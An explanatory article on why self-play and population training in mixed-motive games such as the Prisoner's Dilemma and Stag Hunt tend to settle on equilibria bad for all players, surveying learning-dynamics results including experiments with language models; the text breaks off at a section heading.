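# Why self-play and population training can settle on equilibria that are bad for everyone, and how mixed training tries to avoid it

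## Games in which stable play can be bad for everyone

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it play a game many times against current or past copies of itself. Population training replaces the copies with a set of different policies, which are the rules agents use to pick their actions. The set may grow, evolve or go through selection during training. Both methods have had their best-known successes in contests such as Go, where one side's win is the other side's loss. In traffic, trade and shared fisheries, the parties compete but can also benefit each other. Training in games like these can settle at a point where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, even though every agent is worse off than it had to be.

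*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) follows the economist Thomas Schelling in sorting games by how the players' rewards relate. In a cooperative game, all players share one reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero. In a mixed-motive game, each player has its own reward, and the players' interests only partly align.

### One dilemma, played once

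The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, with no binding agreement between them. The table lists each pair of payoffs with the row player's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. A player therefore earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Two players who see this will both defect and get 0, when they could have gotten 1 each by cooperating.

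A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Each strategy is a best response to the others, meaning that no other strategy would earn its player more while the others stay as they are. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection. Two defectors who switched together would each gain 1, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium because the definition only rules out gains from switching alone, and a player who does that loses 1.

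There are two ways to measure how bad this is. Social welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, which is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one defects, and 0 if both defect. An outcome is Pareto-dominated if another is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. An outcome can have lower welfare than another without being Pareto-dominated by it. For example, welfare is lower when one player defects than when both cooperate, but mutual cooperation does not Pareto-dominate that outcome because the defector's payoff would drop from 2 to 1. Mutual defection has the lowest welfare of the four outcomes and is the only one that is Pareto-dominated, yet it is also the only equilibrium.

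Researchers often grade trained agents by how much any one of them could still gain by deviating, with zero as the mark of success. On the payoffs above, an agent in a cooperating pair could gain 1 by defecting, while an agent in a defecting pair could gain nothing by cooperating. The defecting pair therefore gets a perfect score even though it earns nothing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works this out for a Prisoner's Dilemma with larger payoffs, in which each agent in a cooperating pair could gain 2.

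According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the prisoner's dilemma around 1950 to find out whether people would learn to play what we now call a Nash equilibrium. They had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the two did not settle into constant defection. Flood and Dresher seem to have taken the dilemma as evidence against treating equilibria as the natural solutions of games. Nash replied, in comments on their draft, that a game played a hundred times is a different game from one played once.

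### The same dilemma, repeated

Suppose the two players play the game repeatedly and remember what happened. A payoff t rounds from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A γ of 0.9 can represent either impatience or a one-in-ten chance that the game ends after each round, an equivalence that already appears in Nash's comments to Flood and Dresher.

If both players now adopt a strategy called grim trigger, each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A player who defects today earns 2 today and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when 1/(1 − γ) ≥ 2, or γ ≥ 1/2. Cooperation is worth about 1.67 at γ = 0.4, which is less than the 2 from defecting, and 2.5 at γ = 0.6, which is more.

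Tit-for-tat, a gentler punishment, can also work. It cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it answers one defection with one defection. Against it, a player who cooperates gives up 1 now and gains 2 in the next round, which is again worthwhile when γ is at least 1/2. The two thresholds match only because of these particular payoffs. In Garrido-Merchán's version, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Permanent retaliation still requires a γ of at least 1/2, but tit-for-tat requires at least 2/3, because its lighter punishment deters only more patient players.

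Players who are too impatient have no cooperative equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defection in every round is the only equilibrium below a discount factor of 1/2, while at 1/2 many others appear at once. The running example has the same threshold, because a favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 today, and below 1/2 a return of 2, which comes a round later at the earliest, is worth less than 1 today. Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they both know, they defect in it whatever is said or done in the round before, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash explained Flood and Dresher's result by suggesting that human players could not carry such reasoning through a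 hundred rounds.

Patience makes cooperation possible, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium. Against a partner who always defects, a cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 1 and changes nothing afterwards. Permanent defection is therefore a best response to itself at every discount factor, even 0.99. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its example of how poor an equilibrium can be, since both players earn strictly less than two players of tit-for-tat would. The bad equilibrium also sustains the good one, because the threat to defect for ever is believable only when neither player would gain by stopping once both are defecting.

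The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. If a game is repeated endlessly and the players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce are the payoffs of some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stricter version, in which players must also have reason to carry out their threats when the time comes. Their proof covers all two-player games, and games with more players under a condition on the range of possible payoffs.

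The theorem rules out very little in the running game. A partner who defects can hold a player to 0, so any feasible pair of averages above 0 qualifies. The players could average 1 each per round, or only 0.01 each. One player could also average 1.45 and the other 0.10, if they cooperate together in 55 per cent of rounds and the favoured player defects while the partner cooperates in the other 45 per cent. The disfavoured player accepts this because the alternative is 0. Garrido-Merchán concludes that one learns almost nothing about a repeated dilemma from the statement "the agents reached an equilibrium". He also warns that an agent that cannot condition on past moves can sustain only mutual defection here, whatever its learning algorithm, while a single bit of memory is enough for retaliation. A reported rate of cooperation therefore depends on the agents' memory and the discount factor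 as well as the way they learn.

### Three different problems

"A bad equilibrium" can mean several things, and a cure for one may be useless against another.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is bad for both players, so an algorithm that is better at finding equilibria will reach it faster. Getting a different outcome requires changing the game, for instance by altering the payoffs or letting the players play each other again.

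The repeated dilemma has both good and bad equilibria, so the problem is which one the players reach, known as equilibrium selection. The Stag Hunt raises the same problem in a single round. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 regardless, and one who hunts stag alone gets 1. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, which is worse for both. Unlike in the dilemma, a hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who hunts stag, so the only reason to choose hare is doubt that the partner will hunt stag. Hunting stag is better on average only if the partner joins with a probability above 2/3, which makes hare the safer, or "risk-dominant", choice.

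In bargaining games, players can disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but the first prefers the opera and the second prefers the football. If they meet at the opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If they meet at the football, these payoffs are reversed, and if they miss each other, both get 0. Both meetings are equilibria, and neither Pareto-dominates the other. Social welfare is 3 in each case, so it doesn't favour either one. Failing to agree can also be stable, because there is another equilibrium in which each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then miss each other five times in nine and get 2/3 each on average, less than the 1 either would get by giving in.

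A long repeated dilemma combines the last two problems. Choosing between permanent defection and steady cooperation means selecting the equilibrium that is better for both players. But the players also have a conflict over shares, because one prefers payoffs of 1 each and the other prefers a split of 1.45 and 0.10, so common interest cannot settle the choice.

### When cooperation is a way of behaving

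In a payoff table, "cooperate" is a labelled move, but most environments in which researchers train agents have no such label. An agent takes small actions, such as stepping left, turning or picking something up, and whether it has cooperated depends on their combined effect over hundreds of steps.

The usual model for such environments is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based on the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each player. Players may see only part of the state. A payoff table is a Markov game with one state.

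*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea of a dilemma to Markov games. The experimenter picks one set of policies to count as cooperative and another to count as defecting, has them play each other in every combination, and enters the long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher payoff than mutual defection, than being exploited, and than the average from a 50-50 chance of exploiting or being exploited. There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one) or fear (defecting against a defector yields more than being exploited by one). The running Prisoner's Dilemma example meets the conditions with both motives, and the Stag Hunt meets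 them with fear alone. Because policies in a Markov game can be more or less cooperative, the experimenter has to decide where to divide the two sets, and the table describes only the policies in them.

In Gathering, one of the test games used by Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples that grow back after a while. Each apple is worth 1. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a time. Firing earns nothing, so its only use is to keep the rival away from the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or where a hit kept the rival away for long, and much less where apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues then treated peaceful agents as cooperators and aggressive ones as defectors. When the resulting payoff table was a social dilemma, it was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressors take turns removing each other,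 so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressor gets no such time.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more when both are close by at the capture. Its payoff tables also included Prisoner's Dilemmas, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The larger networks learned the harder skill in each game, which was aiming a beam at a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. These networks were tiny by present standards, with two layers of 32 units by default, so the direction of the effect may not carry over to larger agents. Even for larger agents, though, two games with the same payoff table can differ in how hard cooperation and defection are to learn.

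In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily, the opposite of what one would expect from the retaliation argument. In Gathering, this is because firing at a rival brings no immediate reward but lets the agent collect more apples later. A high discount factor supports cooperation in the repeated dilemma because defecting now leads to punishment later. But these agents chose their actions from what they could see at the moment, and nothing in their training gave them a policy of retaliating for past defections.

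Such dilemmas can also arise when players neither attack nor betray each other. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, model two foragers on a line, with a small known reward where they start and a larger undiscovered one at the far end. They split a reward when they are in the same place. Each forager's strategy is its rate of random exploration. When each adjusts that rate to its own advantage, the pair often ends with both exploring or both staying put, even where the total reward would be higher if only one explored. A simple signal from the forager that has found the far reward removes many of the cases in which both explore. A lower total does not necessarily mean that both foragers are worse off, however. Half of the far reward is worth more than the whole of the near one in this model, so the forager that stays behind may get less when only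 one explores than it would at the equilibrium. The equilibrium with the lower total therefore need not be Pareto-dominated.

### What two-player zero-sum games have that these lack

Self-play does have a sound basis in two-player zero-sum games, because each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium and equilibrium strategies are interchangeable: if one equilibrium pairs x with y and another pairs x′ with y′, then x with y′ is also an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) derive both facts in *Zero Sum Games*.

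Let u be the first player's payoff, which the second player wants to minimize. Since x is a best response to y, u(x, y) is at least u(x′, y). Since y′ is a best response to x′, switching to y cannot lower the payoff, so u(x′, y) is at least u(x′, y′). Hence (x, y) gives the first player at least as much as (x′, y′) does. The same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives the reverse inequality, so all these payoffs are equal. Neither player therefore gains by leaving a mixed pair such as x′ with y.

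So it does not matter which equilibrium a self-play run finds. The agent's strategy guarantees it the value of the game against any opponent, including one from a run that found a different equilibrium. Reaching an equilibrium can still be difficult. In matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, the only equilibrium is for both players to randomise evenly, and Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner restricted to deterministic play will cycle endlessly.

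Both facts fail in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With γ = 0.9, two players who use permanent retaliation are in equilibrium and earn a discounted total of 10 each, while two permanent defectors are also in equilibrium but earn 0. If one player from each equilibrium is paired, the retaliator cooperates once, loses 1, and defects from then on, while the defector gains 2 in the first round and nothing after it. Each could do better by changing alone, the retaliator by defecting from the start (0 instead of −1) and the defector by cooperating (10 instead of 2). So the pair is not in equilibrium, and playing half of an equilibrium worth 10 does not guarantee a player 10 when its partner comes from a different equilibrium. The same problem arises in the battle of the sexes, where a player who has learnt to go to the opera and one who has learnt to go to the football each play half of a good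 equilibrium but together earn 0.

Self-play tends to hide this, because copies of one agent play both sides and their strategies fit together by construction. The rules of the game allow training to settle at either 10 or 0, and the way the agents learn determines which. You can't tell which one a run has reached just because it has stopped changing.

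## Why self-play tends towards mutual defection

The tendency towards defection is easiest to see in agents without memory. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p in every round and player 2 with probability q, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Player 1 earns an average of 2q − p points per round, and player 2 earns 2p − q.

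Many training methods work by gradient ascent. They estimate how a slight increase in each of the agent's adjustable numbers would change its reward, then move each number in the direction that raises the reward. Player 1 can adjust only p, and the gradient of its reward, 2q − p, with respect to p is −1 however often player 2 cooperates. Player 2's gradient with respect to q is also −1, so both probabilities fall to 0.

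If both players lower their probabilities of cooperating by 0.01, player 1 gains 0.01 from its own change and loses 0.02 from its partner's, but its gradient measures only the gain. Two players who start at p = q = 0.5 each earn 0.5 per round. Training lowers both their probabilities and their rewards to 0, even though each player's own changes raise its reward.

### Holding the copy fixed

When the same network plays both sides in self-play, p and q are equal. If p were substituted for q before taking the gradient, the payoff would be 2p − p = p, its gradient would be +1, and training would increase p until cooperation was certain.

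Ordinary self-play doesn't compute that gradient. It makes one copy's moves more or less likely according to the rewards that copy received, and treats the other copy as a fixed part of the environment. If training also uses the other copy's side of the game, it repeats the update with the roles swapped. The shared number then gets a push of −1 twice, so sharing a network speeds up the move towards defection.

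The missing +2 is what player 1 gains when its partner cooperates more. To include it, training would have to credit one copy's moves with the other copy's reward. In a symmetric game, that amounts to rewarding each player with the sum of both payoffs, here p + q, whose gradient is +1. But this is a different objective, and it suits an agent only if its partner will be a copy. The resulting agent cooperates unconditionally, so against a defector it loses 1 per round while the defector gains 2.

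Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents on both objectives in a game called Coins. Two players move around a five-by-five board on which coins of two colours appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but the partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. A player who leaves such a coin alone gives up 1 point and spares the partner a loss of 2, the same numbers as in the running example. Agents trained on their own scores learned to take every coin, and averaged 2 points a game when they played each other. Agents trained on the sum of both scores took only their own colour and averaged 68.

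The Coins agents saw only the current board, so the result confirms the calculation for agents without memory. It is harder to explain why self-play so often fails to reach the cooperative equilibria that memory makes possible.

### When the partner can react

Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability a after player 1 has cooperated and with probability b after player 1 has defected. Suppose also that player 1's later moves do not depend on what happens now. If player 1 cooperates in this round, it gives up 1 immediately. In the next round its partner is more likely to cooperate by a − b, which is worth 2(a − b), or 2γ(a − b) after discounting. Cooperating pays only if this exceeds 1, so

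a − b > 1/(2γ).

Tit-for-tat has a = 1 and b = 0, the largest possible gap, so the condition becomes the familiar γ > 1/2. The gap is 0 for a partner who always cooperates and for one who always defects, so a learner learns to defect against both. A partner's cooperation moves the gradient towards cooperation only if the partner withdraws it after a defection.

At γ = 0.95 the gap has to exceed about 0.53. A partner with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3 clearly returns favours, yet a player who cooperates with it gives up 1 and gets back only 1.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. If a and b are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the gap exceeds d with probability (1 − d)²/2, which is about 11 per cent for d = 0.53. More patience barely helps, because even at γ = 1 the gap must exceed 0.5, and only one random partner in eight qualifies. So in most runs that start from random behaviour, the first push is towards defection.

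Player 1 may also react to its partner, in which case an extra cooperative move changes the partner's next move, which changes player 1's next move, and so on. If both react only to the other's last move, each later response repeats the same comparison between a loss of 1 and a gain of 2γ(a − b), on a smaller scale. The sum is larger in magnitude, but its sign and the threshold stay the same.

A higher return on cooperation lowers the threshold. If a cooperative move gave the partner 5 instead of 2, a gap of 0.21 would be enough at γ = 0.95, and about 31 per cent of random partners would have a gap at least that large.

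### Why cooperation rarely comes back

A pair that has slid into defection could in principle learn to stop defecting, but the information it would need becomes scarce. Player 1 has two reaction probabilities, one for the round after its partner cooperated and one for the round after its partner defected. Training can adjust the first only from rounds in which the partner had just cooperated. If the partner cooperates once in a hundred rounds, only one round in a hundred provides information about how to respond to cooperation.

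Cooperation can recover only if at least one player has a gap above 0.53, which requires it to answer cooperation with cooperation more than half the time. But a player gains from answering that way only if its partner already has such a gap. When neither has one, the gradient still lowers the probability of cooperation, but so weakly that the probability hardly changes.

The way networks represent probabilities weakens the push further. A network usually computes a number θ and converts it into a probability p with an S-shaped function. A small change in θ then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01, where a push in either direction has about a twenty-fifth of the effect it has at p = 0.5.

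Scarce data is only part of the explanation. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of learners and calculated their payoffs exactly instead of sampling games. The game had the same payoffs as the running example. Each strategy set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible combinations of moves in the previous round. Both learners started from random strategies. At each step, a learner tried a slightly altered strategy and kept it only if it earned more against the partner's current one.

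Out of 100,000 such runs, about 6 per cent ended in mutual cooperation, fewer ended with the players taking turns to cooperate, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. Pairs that began as unconditional defectors never learned to cooperate, however large McAvoy and colleagues made the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost. Pairs that began with random strategies cooperated more often when the benefit was larger, as the threshold would suggest, but two selfish learners needed a substantial benefit to cooperate reliably. The 6 per cent can't be compared directly with the 11 per cent above, because these strategies also respond to a player's own last move and both players change as they learn.

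### A favourable start is not enough

In an appendix, Lerer and Peysakhovich report a self-play experiment set up to favour cooperation. The agents played a repeated dilemma that ended with probability 0.05 after each round, so γ was in effect 0.95. They remembered both players' last moves, and each game began as if both had just cooperated. The agents could therefore have learned tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates after both players make the same move and defects otherwise. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that people do learn to cooperate in laboratory games with parameters like these.

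They trained the agents by policy gradient, a form of the gradient ascent described above that estimates the gradient from sampled games. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. They varied w, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and set the cooperator's payoff in that case to −1.5w. Cooperation emerged reliably only at values of w for which the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

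The paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of that exceptional game. The main text of the appendix puts w below 0, where cooperating is the better move whatever the partner does. The caption to the results gives a temptation payoff of 0.5 and also calls cooperation dominant there. Under the definition above, cooperation is not dominant at w = 0.5, because a player facing a defector gets −0.75 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. That game is a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates with a probability above 0.6.

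The two statements are consistent if w was the gain over mutual cooperation. A temptation payoff of 0.5 would then mean w = −0.5, a lone cooperator would get +0.75, and cooperating would be better against either move. On both readings, a player facing a cooperator gets 0.5 for defecting and 1 for cooperating, so there was no temptation to defect. The uncertainty affects only how much credit self-play deserves in that one case, because cooperating is risky in a Stag Hunt but not when it is the dominant move.

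Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that constant defection often has a larger basin of attraction than the strategies that maintain cooperation, meaning that learning ends in constant defection from a wider range of starting points. This is a tendency, since their agents and those of McAvoy and colleagues could also have reached cooperative equilibria, and a minority of McAvoy and colleagues' agents did.

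### What Sandholm and Crites found

In the oldest experiment in this line, Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had Q-learners play the repeated game against tit-for-tat and against each other. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, cite this work for the finding that small neural networks tend to converge to constant defection. The actual results were more varied, and Barto (1996) describes them in some detail in the project's final report, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*.

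A Q-learner estimates the long-run reward for each move in each situation, called a Q-value, and corrects the estimate after every round. Some of these agents stored their Q-values in a table indexed by the last one, two or three rounds. Others used a recurrent network, which can in principle retain information from much further back. The payoffs were 0.3 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for mutual defection, 0.5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Each pair played 300,000 rounds, mostly at a discount factor of 0.95.

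Against tit-for-tat, every type of agent learned to play optimally. Sandholm and Crites varied the discount factor for a table learner, and it found the best reply each time. It always defected at discount factors up to 0.2, alternated between defection and cooperation from 0.25 to 0.65, and always cooperated at 0.7 and above. So the algorithm could learn to cooperate when its partner's reactions rewarded cooperation.

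Two learners together did much worse, and Barto writes that "clear cooperation seldom emerged". Pairs with at least one recurrent network played uncooperatively. Pairs of table learners earned far more in total, though often unequally. In one recurring pattern, one player always cooperated while the other defected every second round. With these payoffs, the cooperator averages 0.15 and the other player 0.4. This is a lopsided form of cooperation, but even the exploited player earns more than the 0.1 it would get from mutual defection.

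Exploration strongly affected how often the agents cooperated. The agents chose moves partly at random, and the amount of randomness was multiplied by 0.999 each round until it was small enough to switch off. With the published settings, that happened after about 6,200 of the 300,000 rounds. When Sandholm and Crites raised the factor to 0.9999, exploration lasted about ten times as long and the agents tended to cooperate significantly more. When neither agent explored, they also cooperated frequently, but only because their random initial Q-values happened to favour it. Some of the cooperation in experiments like this therefore comes from the starting values rather than from learning.

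The accounts seem to disagree about memory. According to the abstract of the journal paper, agents with longer histories fared best, while Barto reports clearly more cooperation when both agents remembered only one round. These findings can both be true, because the first is about which agent gets the larger share and the second is about how much the two agents cooperate. When a long-memory agent met a short-memory one, the long-memory agent did slightly better on average, but pairs of short-memory agents cooperated more.

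In Q-learning, unlike in the gradient calculation, each agent estimates the value of both moves and mostly picks the higher one, so errors in the estimates can lead a pair to either cooperate or defect. Dolgopolov proves in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* that a wide class of such algorithms always ends in one of two states, and that the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether the players cooperate or defect. Selfish learning therefore often leads to constant defection, but not with every algorithm.

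### Language models trained on their own reward

Most of these agents began training with no prior knowledge, but large language models have already learned from a great deal of human text, including much about fairness and keeping promises. They often cooperate in such games before any further training. Piche and colleagues tested whether this cooperation survives that training, using three two-player games of ten rounds each.

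The first is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The instructions don't name the game, and they label the moves A and B, so that a model can't simply rely on text about the dilemma from its training data.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each player values every item of a given type at either 1 or 10, and both know all the values. They always value at least one type differently, though each player's values add up to the same total. The players simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If they ask for more of a type than there is, they share it in proportion to their claims. Both do best if each item goes to whoever values it more, but a player always gets a little extra by claiming everything.

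Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. The only items are ten coins. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each sends the other a message, and then both make their claims. Both players see the hands and claims before the next round, so they can detect a lie and punish it.

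The table gives a player's average payoff per round for each pairing, calculated from the rules. A cooperator claims what it values more and leaves the rest, splitting evenly where values are equal. A greedy player claims everything. The figures for Trust-and-Split apply when messages are honest.

| | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy against a cooperator | Cooperator against a greedy player |
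|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

All three have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the temptation to defect is small in the last two. In Trust-and-Split, a player who cooperates gives up only 2.5 per round, and the partner gains 25. In Split No-Comm, the figures are 14.2 and 59.2. If players chose only between these two policies in Split No-Comm, the average gap between a and b would have to exceed only 0.27 to favor cooperation at the discount factor of 0.9 that Piche and colleagues used.

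They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used multi-agent GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which plays a group of games from the same random seed so that item values and hands are identical across the group. For each move, it adds up the player's own discounted rewards from that point on and subtracts the average for the other games in the group. It then makes the text the model produced for that move more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. This accounts for the partner's reactions within a game, because they affect the player's later rewards, but not for how the player's moves affect what the partner will learn.

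Every model family ended at greedy play in every game. In the disguised dilemma, all the models began with average rewards above the greedy level and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models rose above that level for a while before collapsing, while Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the trained models made the highest possible claim for every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly, but then ignored this information and both claimed all the coins.

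Other experiments count against simpler explanations for this result. The models could work out the efficient way to play Trust-and-Split, since they averaged 49.9 out of a maximum of 50 when Piche and colleagues used the same method with the sum of both players' rewards. Piche and colleagues also found no difference when they trained on games of random length, although a fixed length of ten rounds gives players who know which round is the last a reason to defect throughout. Cooperation was possible in the ten-round format, because most runs with a different method, Advantage Alignment, reached it in all three games. In three further runs per game, the models played against stored earlier versions of themselves as well as the latest copy, and they still ended at or near the greedy payoffs, with exactly 1.0 per round in the disguised dilemma.

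### Would a stronger cooperative habit have survived?

Llama and Gemma started the two splitting games with low rewards, so their runs there show only that selfish training failed to create cooperation. The disguised dilemma is better evidence that such training can destroy cooperation, because every model started above the greedy level and lost that advantage.

Piche and colleagues used neutral labels for the moves, which may have weakened their models' habit of cooperating. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models that played against themselves under different wordings. When the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated in nearly every round, whatever the payoffs. When the moves were called Circle and Square, all four models played an erratic mixture of the two. Piche and colleagues' models therefore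 probably began without the strongest form of the habit, so their experiment doesn't show how long a model would keep cooperating if it started out doing so almost every time.

A model that nearly always cooperates changes slowly at first, because the factor p(1 − p), where p is its probability of cooperating, is as small at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.01. A short training run might therefore leave it looking unharmed, but it would still be moving towards defection. If its habit is to respond to the word "cooperate" and ignore the payoffs, we can't infer from that habit how it responds to a defection. If it doesn't respond at all, its partner's gradient points towards defection from the first step.

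How a model reacts to defection therefore matters more than how often it cooperates, and models differ widely. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and rarely retaliated against a partner who defected only occasionally, while GPT-4 switched to permanent defection after a single defection. Those models are old now, but selfish training could build cooperation on the less forgiving habit, because constant defection scores worse against it. In the ten-round dilemma above, a player who always defects against a partner who never retaliates collects 50 points, compared with 30 if both cooperate throughout. Against a partner who never forgives, the same player collects only 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

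## Which equilibrium learning reaches, and how hard it is to reach a good one

The Stag Hunt is a simple game for studying which of two equilibria learning reaches. The version below has slightly different payoffs from the earlier one. The table lists only the row player's payoffs because the game is symmetric.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 3 |

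Two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 3 each. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than the other. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two moves, this means that hare is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to make either move. Against such a partner, stag gets 2 on average and hare gets 2.5. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, stag gets 4q on average and hare gets 2q + 3(1 − q), so stag is better only when q is above 0.6.

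For a player without memory who hunts stag with probability p, and whose partner does so with probability q, the gradient of the reward with respect to p is 5q − 3. If one network plays both sides, p equals q, so self-play ends at stag if p starts above 0.6 and at hare if it starts below. Networks often start close to random, and from p = 0.5 they learn to hunt hare. Two separate learners that adjust p and q directly, at the same rate, reach stag only if p + q starts above 1.2. This is true of 32 per cent of the possible starting pairs, and the rest lead to hare, the worse equilibrium.

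The threshold depends on the payoffs. If two stag hunters got 6 each instead of 4, it would fall to 0.43, and a pair that started at random would learn to hunt stag. Keeping the payoff at 4 but rewarding each hunter for the partner's payoff as well as its own would lower the threshold to 0.4.

### Moves that look bad on average

Researchers in multi-agent learning call one cause of such failures relative overgeneralisation. A learner scores each move by its average result against whatever its partner does. While the partner is still trying different moves, a move that does tolerably against everything looks better than one that does very well against only one reply.

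This can happen even when the agents have exactly the same interests. Suppose two robots share a reward for moving a table. They get 10 if they pull it towards the same door, left or right, and −20 if they pull towards different doors. They get 2 if both leave it alone and 0 if only one pulls. Against a partner that picks among the three moves at random, pulling towards either door averages −3.3 and leaving the table alone averages 0.67. Both robots learn to leave it alone, and then neither gains by pulling on its own. A central planner would pick one door for both robots and get 10. Garrido-Merchán warns that treating a shared-reward game as a single-agent problem hides this difficulty. The best total reward is the same in both problems, but separate learners also need to know which of several equally good joint moves to make.

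Two hunters who have already settled on stag can tolerate a lot of exploration. If one hunter's partner moves at random in a fraction e of rounds, the partner hunts stag with probability 1 − e/2, which stays above the 0.6 threshold for stag to be the better choice when e is below 0.8. Harsher penalties make the good equilibrium more fragile. If the payoff for hunting stag alone were −10 instead of 0, the threshold would be 0.87, and hare would be the better choice if the partner explored in more than about 27 per cent of rounds.

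The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also becomes a Stag Hunt if the players choose once, at the start, between grim trigger and permanent defection. Using the totals worked out earlier for γ = 0.9, grim trigger is the better choice whenever the partner picks it with probability above 1/9. Cooperation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant in this game, so it should be easy to learn. But selfish learners start with random policies instead of a choice between these two strategies, and most random policies retaliate too weakly to make cooperation the better response.

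### Rare mistakes

The starting point matters less if players keep making occasional mistakes, because enough mistakes close together can move a group from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose ten hunters meet at random, and one hunter at a time reconsiders its move. It picks the best reply to the group's current mix of moves, except that with a small probability ε it picks the other move.

If all ten hunt hare, six must switch by mistake before stag is as good a reply as hare, whereas if all ten hunt stag, four mistakes are enough to make the two equally good. The chance of leaving hare is therefore on the order of ε⁶, and the chance of leaving stag is on the order of ε⁴. At ε = 0.01, the group is roughly ten thousand times as likely to leave stag as to leave hare.

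An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the group spends there stays above zero as ε shrinks towards zero. Only the hare equilibrium is stochastically stable here, and game theorists have found that the risk-dominant equilibrium has this property in many similar games. But the result describes the very long run. At ε = 0.01, four mistakes in a row occur about once in a hundred million attempts, and a group of a hundred hunters would need forty to switch equilibria. Most training runs would end long before that, at whichever equilibrium their starting point favoured.

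### The learning rule can reverse the choice

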